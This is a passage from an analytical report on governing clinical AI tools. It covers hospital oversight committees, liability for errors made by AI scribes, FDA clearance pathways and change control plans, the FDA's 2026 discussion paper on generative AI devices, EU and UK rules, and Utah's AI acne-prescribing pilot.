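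Hussein and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that any framework improves outcomes, and they call for randomized trials. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, found 19 frameworks, only six of which came from primary studies. They rated 17 of the 19 at 3 or below out of 7 for implementability, which includes feasibility and the resources needed. A hospital using one of these low-rated frameworks would have to work out much of the practical detail itself, though the framework may still work in practice.

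One study of Romanian hospital nurses, *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, comes closer to a test. The share of nurses who used the system according to procedure was 22.2% on wards with none of four governance supports and 83.3% on wards with all four. After adjustment for other factors, each additional support was associated with 32% higher odds of correct use, but the 95% interval ran from 23% lower to 124% higher. The apparent benefit could therefore be due to chance or to other differences between the nurses. Even a clear result would have been only about following procedure, because the study did not measure patients' health.

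### Hospitals that publish operating figures

A few health systems have published figures about their own programmes:

| Organization | Figures |
|---|---|
| CommonSpirit Health (150 hospitals) | 260 active tools and 17 rejected proposals |
| WellSpan Health (9 hospitals) | 21 tools in use |
| Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center | 26 AI models registered, evaluated and monitored in the committee's first year |
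| Duke University Health System | 52 models under oversight when it described its programme in 2022 |

The first two rows come from the American Hospital Association's article. The cancer center's figure comes from the Scottsdale Institute's *Responsible AI Governance in Oncology at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center* (2025), and Duke's comes from Hussein and colleagues.

CommonSpirit's figures are the most informative because they include rejections. Its 25-member committee also dropped an ambient scribe vendor during contract negotiations because the vendor couldn't meet its requirements on the use of patient data. These decisions show that the committee can overrule a department that wants a tool or already has one. The rejection rate can't be calculated without the total number of proposals. It would be about 6% if the committee had reviewed all 260 active tools, but some may be older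 than the committee.

None of these figures show how many tools a hospital suspended for poor performance. Errors tend to become public as anecdotes. At Intermountain, for example, a tool summarized a nurse's note about housekeeping preparing a room as saying that the care team had "cleaned the patient". Knowing how many such errors staff found, and in how many summaries, would be more useful.

### Formal structures first, or learning through use

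Cary and colleagues want hospitals to set up a committee, a charter, a register of models, risk levels and approval stages before they select or pilot any tool. They argue that hospitals often adopt AI without thorough oversight, which can burden clinicians and harm patients. The American Medical Association's *AI moving fast, health systems need guardrails* similarly advises health systems to "build governance before scale".

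Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, argue that hospitals develop much of their ability to govern AI by using it. They analysed 17 sets of internal documents from an 18-month project at a large teaching hospital in Hebei, China. The hospital introduced a chatbot that interviews patients before appointments, a tool that suggests cancer treatments to specialists, and a model that estimates the level of a drug in a patient's blood. The chatbot completed more than 24,000 interactions in five departments.

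Problems during the project led to new rules. Inconsistent laboratory data forced staff to reconcile records by hand until several departments agreed on a standard format. The hospital also suspended the cancer tool because clinicians were unsure what role its suggestions should play. It later formally defined them as advice. The paper also attributes a suspension, possibly the same one, to confusion over who could approve model updates. Tian and colleagues derived six needs from such episodes: a permanent organizational owner, shared infrastructure, regulatory and ethical approval, coordination between professions, a way to expand, and oversight throughout the lifecycle.

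The case also supports assigning responsibility in advance. The hospital created an AI laboratory with a formal mandate before wider clinical use, and it completed a national regulatory filing before switching on the cancer tool. It could also have decided in advance who approves updates. Some of the researchers helped document the project as it happened, and they had no comparison hospital or data on patients' health, so the study can't show that learning through use is safer or faster.

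The two sides mainly disagree about how much a hospital needs in place on the first day. It is acceptable to learn from a badly formatted laboratory result if staff can correct it before it affects anyone, but not from a patient taking more than three times the intended dose of prednisone. Before using an AI scribe on patients, a hospital should at least have an owner for the tool, a way to report errors and someone who can switch it off. It can work out the best format for monthly reports later.

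Hospitals could compromise by practising on low-risk tools. Saad Bashir of Amigo AI, which helps health systems build AI agents, recommends this in the American Hospital Association's article as a way to "grow that governance muscle". But a committee that has reviewed only scheduling software has no experience with dose errors.

### The burden on small hospitals

FAIR-AI requires someone with data science training, and Level 3 of HAIRA requires a team. North Country has no data science department, so its committee relies on people with other jobs. A committee of six that meets for an hour a month uses 72 staff hours a year, not counting time spent reading vendors' documents. The example clinic lacks even the IT department and quality team needed for Level 2, which Hussein and colleagues call the ideal minimum for organizations that already use AI.

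Batchelder and Dale argue that small hospitals may need governance more than large ones because they have fewer resources to keep track of their tools. That may be true, but they still need staff to do the work. The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance is more practical for these hospitals because it lets them use their existing quality and safety groups and get monitoring help from vendors. Vendors have an interest in their tools appearing to work well, though, so the hospital should keep its own error reports.

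Wells and colleagues suggest that smaller health systems may need regional partnerships to review high-risk tools, but don't explain how these would work. Hospitals that pool their local testing could also review the scribe together and negotiate one contract, but each would still need someone local who can suspend use of the scribe.

### Who is liable

A hospital can assign someone a task, but it can't decide alone who must compensate an injured patient. *Artificial intelligence in oncology* lists as an open question who is liable when a clinician acts on an AI error. *AI-driven multi-omics integration in breast cancer* notes that clinicians, hospitals and developers may share responsibility. Both are reviews of cancer care rather than legal rulings, and liability in any one case depends on local law and the facts.

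In the prednisone case, the patient could have arguments against several parties. The first doctor signed a note with the wrong dose, and the second prescribed from it without checking. The hospital might be liable for its employees' mistakes, and for its own if it failed to train them or ignored earlier reports. The vendor might be liable if it knew that the scribe confused 15 with 50 and didn't warn its customers.

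A policy that clinicians remain accountable therefore doesn't settle whether the hospital itself is liable. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from SAGES, an American society of surgeons, says institutions are responsible for training staff to use equipment properly. It recommends that a committee make sure developers supply manuals, training and safety guidelines, and that hospitals audit performance periodically. Records of this work could help a hospital show that it took reasonable care, but they could also hurt its defence if they show that the committee did nothing about five reports of wrong doses.

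The review of breast cancer AI recommends deciding before deployment who reviews a tool's output, who can override it, how staff record disagreements and how the hospital audits harmful decisions. For an AI scribe, the contract should also cover how long the vendor keeps recordings and logs, how quickly it must disclose known faults, and who pays for an investigation. If the vendor deletes the audio after two weeks and a pharmacist calls with a question a month later, nobody will be able to check what the doctor said.

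## What regulators require, and where their rules stop

How much a vendor must prove before selling a clinical AI tool depends mainly on whether the law treats the tool as a medical device. In the United States, the FDA reviews most AI devices before sale, but much of the software hospitals now use probably falls outside its authority.

### Which tools count as devices

Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the exclusions, which cover software for administration, healthy living, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. The Act also excludes some clinical decision support software. To be excluded, this software must advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice, and it can't analyse medical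 images.

Applied to the tools discussed so far, the rules probably work out like this:

| Tool | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brain haemorrhage detector | Device | It analyses scans |
| Kidney warnings shown to doctors | Not a device | The doctor can check the drug and the kidney result |
| The same warnings sent to patients | Device | The exclusion covers only advice to professionals |
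| Ambient scribe | Not a device | It drafts a record |
| Agent that prepares orders | Uncertain | Each function needs its own answer |

The second and third rows could describe identical software, because legal status depends on what the maker intends the software to do and for whom, and corresponds only loosely to risk. An AI scribe that writes 50 mg instead of 15 mg can seriously harm a patient, yet its vendor may never have to show the FDA any evidence. The hospital's own tests may then be the only ones done by anyone outside the company.

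### What clearance requires

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI devices are in Class II and reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo pathway instead. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Of the 691 AI devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 668 used the 510(k) pathway, 20 used De Novo and three had premarket approval.

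A 510(k) for a haemorrhage detector might show that the software finds bleeds on 300 stored scans about as well as an older product. That is useful evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether patients get treated sooner. The older product may itself have reached the market through the same kind of comparison.

The FDA's public summaries often contain little about testing. Only 368 of the 691 summaries listed a study type, and six of those studies were randomized trials. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 22.8% of the devices had no reported clinical testing, and 8.6% had a reported formal trial.

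### Three devices out of 1,357

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, *PLOS Digital Health*, 2026) analyzes every AI device authorized by December 5, 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
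| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient-centred outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

The last row includes only trials whose main outcome was something like death, serious illness, hospitalization or quality of life. These trials did not necessarily show that patients benefited. Another 28 of the 34 trials mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute, and three measured effects on the process of care.

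The researchers started with the FDA's list and a catalogue from the American College of Radiology. They ran an automated search of PubMed, a database of medical articles, for device and manufacturer names combined with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also collected trial numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries and searched for publications that cited them.

This method could miss many studies. A 510(k) summary describes the evidence at clearance, so it is unlikely to mention a trial that began later. Some summaries weren't available in full, and an article may describe "a deep learning system" without naming the product. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically search for unregistered studies.

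The article's reference list suggests that the analysis missed at least one important trial. The list includes MASAI, a large randomized trial of AI in Swedish breast screening, which tested Transpara, an FDA-cleared product. Yet the analysis counts no trials conducted in a single country outside the United States, except possibly one whose location was unknown. The count of 34 also includes four studies that the article's own table classifies as retrospective.

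The main conclusion would hold even if the true number of devices tested on patient-centred outcomes were ten times the analysis's count, because that would still be only 2% of the total. But the analysis had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it can't show that AI devices are less well tested than others. One of its main examples of failure, the Epic sepsis model, also concerns a different problem. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, but hospitals had adopted it without FDA clearance.

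Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that makers run trials of at least 2,000 patients after clearance, with patient-centred outcomes. By the formula used earlier for the Kenyan trial, 2,000 independent patients in two equal groups could reliably detect a fall from 20% to about 15% in a common outcome. If the outcome affects only 2% of patients, the trial could reliably detect only a fall to about 0.6% or lower. One minimum size therefore can't suit every device, and 2,000 patients would rarely be enough to compare results between subgroups.

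### Planned updates

Clearance applies to a product as it was when the FDA reviewed it. A maker that changes the product significantly usually needs a new 510(k), or a supplement if the device has premarket approval. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker make changes the FDA has accepted in advance without a new submission. The plan describes what the maker will change and how it will test the result. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, Congress authorized it in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025.

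Suppose the maker of the haemorrhage detector wants to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. Its plan might require each new version to find at least 92% of bleeds on 2,000 reserved scans, and at least 88% for each make of scanner. The maker can release a version without another submission only if it meets both thresholds, which rules out one that misses 15% of bleeds on one make, even if its average has improved.

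This works well when the maker controls the changes and each answer is right or wrong. A generative tool often meets neither condition. Its maker may rent a language model from another company and be unable to describe the next release in advance. Anthropic gave 60 days' notice before retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the FDA's target for deciding on a 510(k) is 90 days, excluding time the maker spends answering questions. Without a plan that covers the replacement, the maker of a cleared device could lose its old model before it had permission to use the new one.

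The range of possible answers is a harder problem. After an update, a chatbot cleared to explain blood pressure tablets might start advising patients on changing the dose. It could pass every test in the plan while doing something the FDA never reviewed.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) adds that existing quality rules call for new checks after a design change, but a generative product's performance can drift even when the design hasn't changed. Lenz still thinks change control plans could help. A plan could, for example, limit what the tool may do and allow any replacement model that passes a fixed set of tests. The tests would then have to cover the whole product, including parts such as speech-to-text that are missing from Hyperscribe's test cases.

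### The FDA's ideas for generative devices

Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorized any generative AI device. The Congressional Research Service found none as of June 2026, and MedTech Dive reported the same in September. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) names UpDoc, a product that uses a language model and was cleared by the FDA in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get clearance, describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. That may explain the disagreement, since a product can use a language model to talk to patients without letting it make the medical decisions.

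On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about generative AI-enabled medical devices. According to the agency's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

The paper proposes judging risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, which has four levels. The kidney software could be built at any of them:

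| Level | What the kidney software would do |
|---|---|
| Non-directive information | Show the latest kidney result beside the order |
| Action-directing information | Tell the doctor to choose another painkiller |
| Action under supervision | Change the order once the doctor approves |
| Fully autonomous action | Change the order by itself |

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Innolitics reports that the FDA's examples rate advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low risk and advice on adjusting insulin as high risk, even though the software only provides information. The examples also treat prescribing antibiotics autonomously for confirmed strep throat as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

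The FDA wouldn't consider a firm recommendation less directive because the chatbot added "talk to your doctor." It would also consider how a long conversation might move from general information to specific instructions. Sending every patient to the emergency department would count as a failure, because unnecessary visits also cause harm.

Before sale, the maker would test the finished product, with its instructions, data sources and screen design, not just the underlying model. The proposed tests cover ten areas, including recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended use, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses and working equally well for different patient groups.

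For the second step, which the FDA calls clinical confirmation, the maker could test the product on past patient inputs, run it silently on live patients, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or carry out a prospective study. Not every product would need a prospective study. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA is also asking how to choose outcomes and sample sizes, and whether to compare a product with the care patients would otherwise get. A mediocre chatbot could do well in that comparison if patients would otherwise get no care.

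The FDA would accept an LLM judge only if it is independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer. That would rule out the ratings that OpenAI models gave in the first Kenyan study of AI Consult.

These proposals combine the main kinds of evaluation that Shah and colleagues found too narrow, and add monitoring. But they still concern the maker's product, so a hospital would have to decide for itself who reads the results and who can switch the tool off.

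Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies three further gaps. The FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which generative tools are devices, how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the two axes relate to device Classes I to III. A vendor could therefore place its chatbot on the grid and still not know whether it needed a trial.

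### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitors the product more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the original tests on a schedule and after changes, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift.

Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a product on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to such companies, but its argument is still persuasive because even the randomized trial of AI Consult couldn't rule out rare serious harm.

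Early clearance exposes patients to risk while monitoring gathers evidence, and both adverse-event databases and clinics' own reviews can be slow to reveal problems. It would be easier to defend if the FDA set the review schedule and the threshold for withdrawal before sale. Otherwise, a maker could benefit from early clearance and then find reasons to delay the checks.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the trade. Earlier guidance already let data collected after sale fill some gaps, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data.

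The paper also proposes a voluntary file in which a model's developer could confidentially tell the FDA about training data, known failures and planned updates. Makers of medical products could cite the file in their applications. The file would help FDA reviewers, but hospitals couldn't read it, and a developer with little medical business may see no reason to submit one.

### What the comments dispute

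The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is over who should be responsible for safety and performance. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing care providers want the makers to be responsible, arguing that makers are best placed to evaluate their own products. That argument is convincing for faults in the model, which a clinic of eight can't investigate, but less so for local failures, such as a laboratory feed that stops sending kidney results.

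The FDA suggests that AI tools for patients may be riskier because patients often can't check the answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) to treating a tool as riskier simply because its user is a patient. It contrasts a tool that prepares information for a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication.

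The Chamber is right about that example, but its reasoning also supports much of the FDA's concern. It wants the risk rating to reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts, and nobody reviews what a chatbot tells the woman who asks at midnight about her dizziness.

The Chamber also wants objective criteria for placing products on the grid, with worked examples, and no sudden jump in requirements between neighbouring levels. It fears that makers would otherwise design products to fit just below a boundary. For example, a company might reword "stop taking this tablet" as "some people stop taking this tablet" without changing what patients do. The Chamber would replace broad tests of "competency" with tests of specific tasks, which would help clinics see what a product can't do.

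Some of these disagreements predate the paper. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. Healthcare Dive reports that in an earlier consultation on monitoring, patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies opposed new requirements.

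News coverage since the October 19 deadline has been about the comments, not a further FDA proposal. Formal guidance could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and key guidance only years after that. In the meantime, device makers may learn more about what the agency accepts from individual clearances than from any document.

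### Transparency rules and other countries

Other American agencies regulate parts of clinical AI that the FDA doesn't. Conteh and colleagues describe HTI-1, a rule from the federal office for health information technology. It requires makers of certified health record software to give users information about the predictive decision support tools they supply, such as the intended use, training data and test results. This could help the example clinic find out whether a tool's developers tested it on patients over 70.

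The rule requires disclosure but sets no minimum performance, so a vendor can comply by reporting a weak result. In December 2025 the office proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider reduction in its rules. A clinic that depends on the information should therefore require it in the vendor contract.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by giving duties to hospitals as well as makers. It classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. The maker must then manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and monitor the product after sale. The hospital must assign competent people to oversee the AI, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk. American device clearance largely leaves the decision to suspend use to the hospital.

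These duties don't yet apply to AI medical devices. The Act originally set August 2, 2027, as the start date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2, 2028. Meanwhile, makers must still meet the EU's ordinary medical device rules.

Britain has tried working out the evidence requirements with makers before settling the rules. Since 2024, its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has run the AI Airlock programme, in which selected companies explore, under supervision, how to test new kinds of AI product. This is a sensible way to learn about problems such as AI making up statements, but it reaches only a few products, and participants may get help that their competitors don't.

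### Utah's prescribing pilot

American states also make their own rules, and Utah has begun to let AI systems do work normally reserved for clinicians. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot, started on October 5, in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

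On the FDA's proposed axes, this tool would be highly autonomous once the first stage ends, but most of its mistakes would have limited consequences. Acne is therefore a reasonable place to start. State approval doesn't settle whether the software is also a device under federal law.

The first stage protects those 100 patients from any error the physician notices. How much it reveals about the tool depends on how common errors are:

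| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in 100 patients | Chance of at least one in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 500 | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2% | 10% |

The first stage would almost certainly catch a tool that often chooses the wrong cream. But a tool that made no errors in 100 patients could still have an error rate of about 3%, and one that made none in 500 could still have a rate of about 0.6%. If 50,000 people later used the service, a rate of 0.6% would mean 300 errors.

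These figures are also accurate only if the physician recognizes every error. For example, doctors usually avoid prescribing retinoid creams during pregnancy, but if the AI doesn't ask about pregnancy and the patient doesn't mention it, a physician who reads only the conversation may approve the prescription. Reviewers who see the AI's choice before making their own may also agree with it too readily. Asking them to choose a treatment first for some patients would be a better test, and contacting patients a few weeks later could reveal reactions that a review of prescriptions would miss.

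A larger weekly sample is more likely to catch errors. Suppose the service writes 400 prescriptions a week, four of them wrong, and a physician checks 20 at random. The sample would contain an error in only about 18% of weeks. On average, the physician would find the first error after five or six weeks, by which time about 22 patients would have received a wrong prescription. Checking 100 a week would shorten the wait to between one and two weeks. The physician could also check every unusual case, such as a patient with several allergies.

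Patient numbers alone are a poor reason to loosen supervision. Reaching the 500th patient shows that people want the service, but the decision to loosen supervision should depend on the errors found in those 500 cases. If the model changes, the AI should also return to an earlier stage of supervision.
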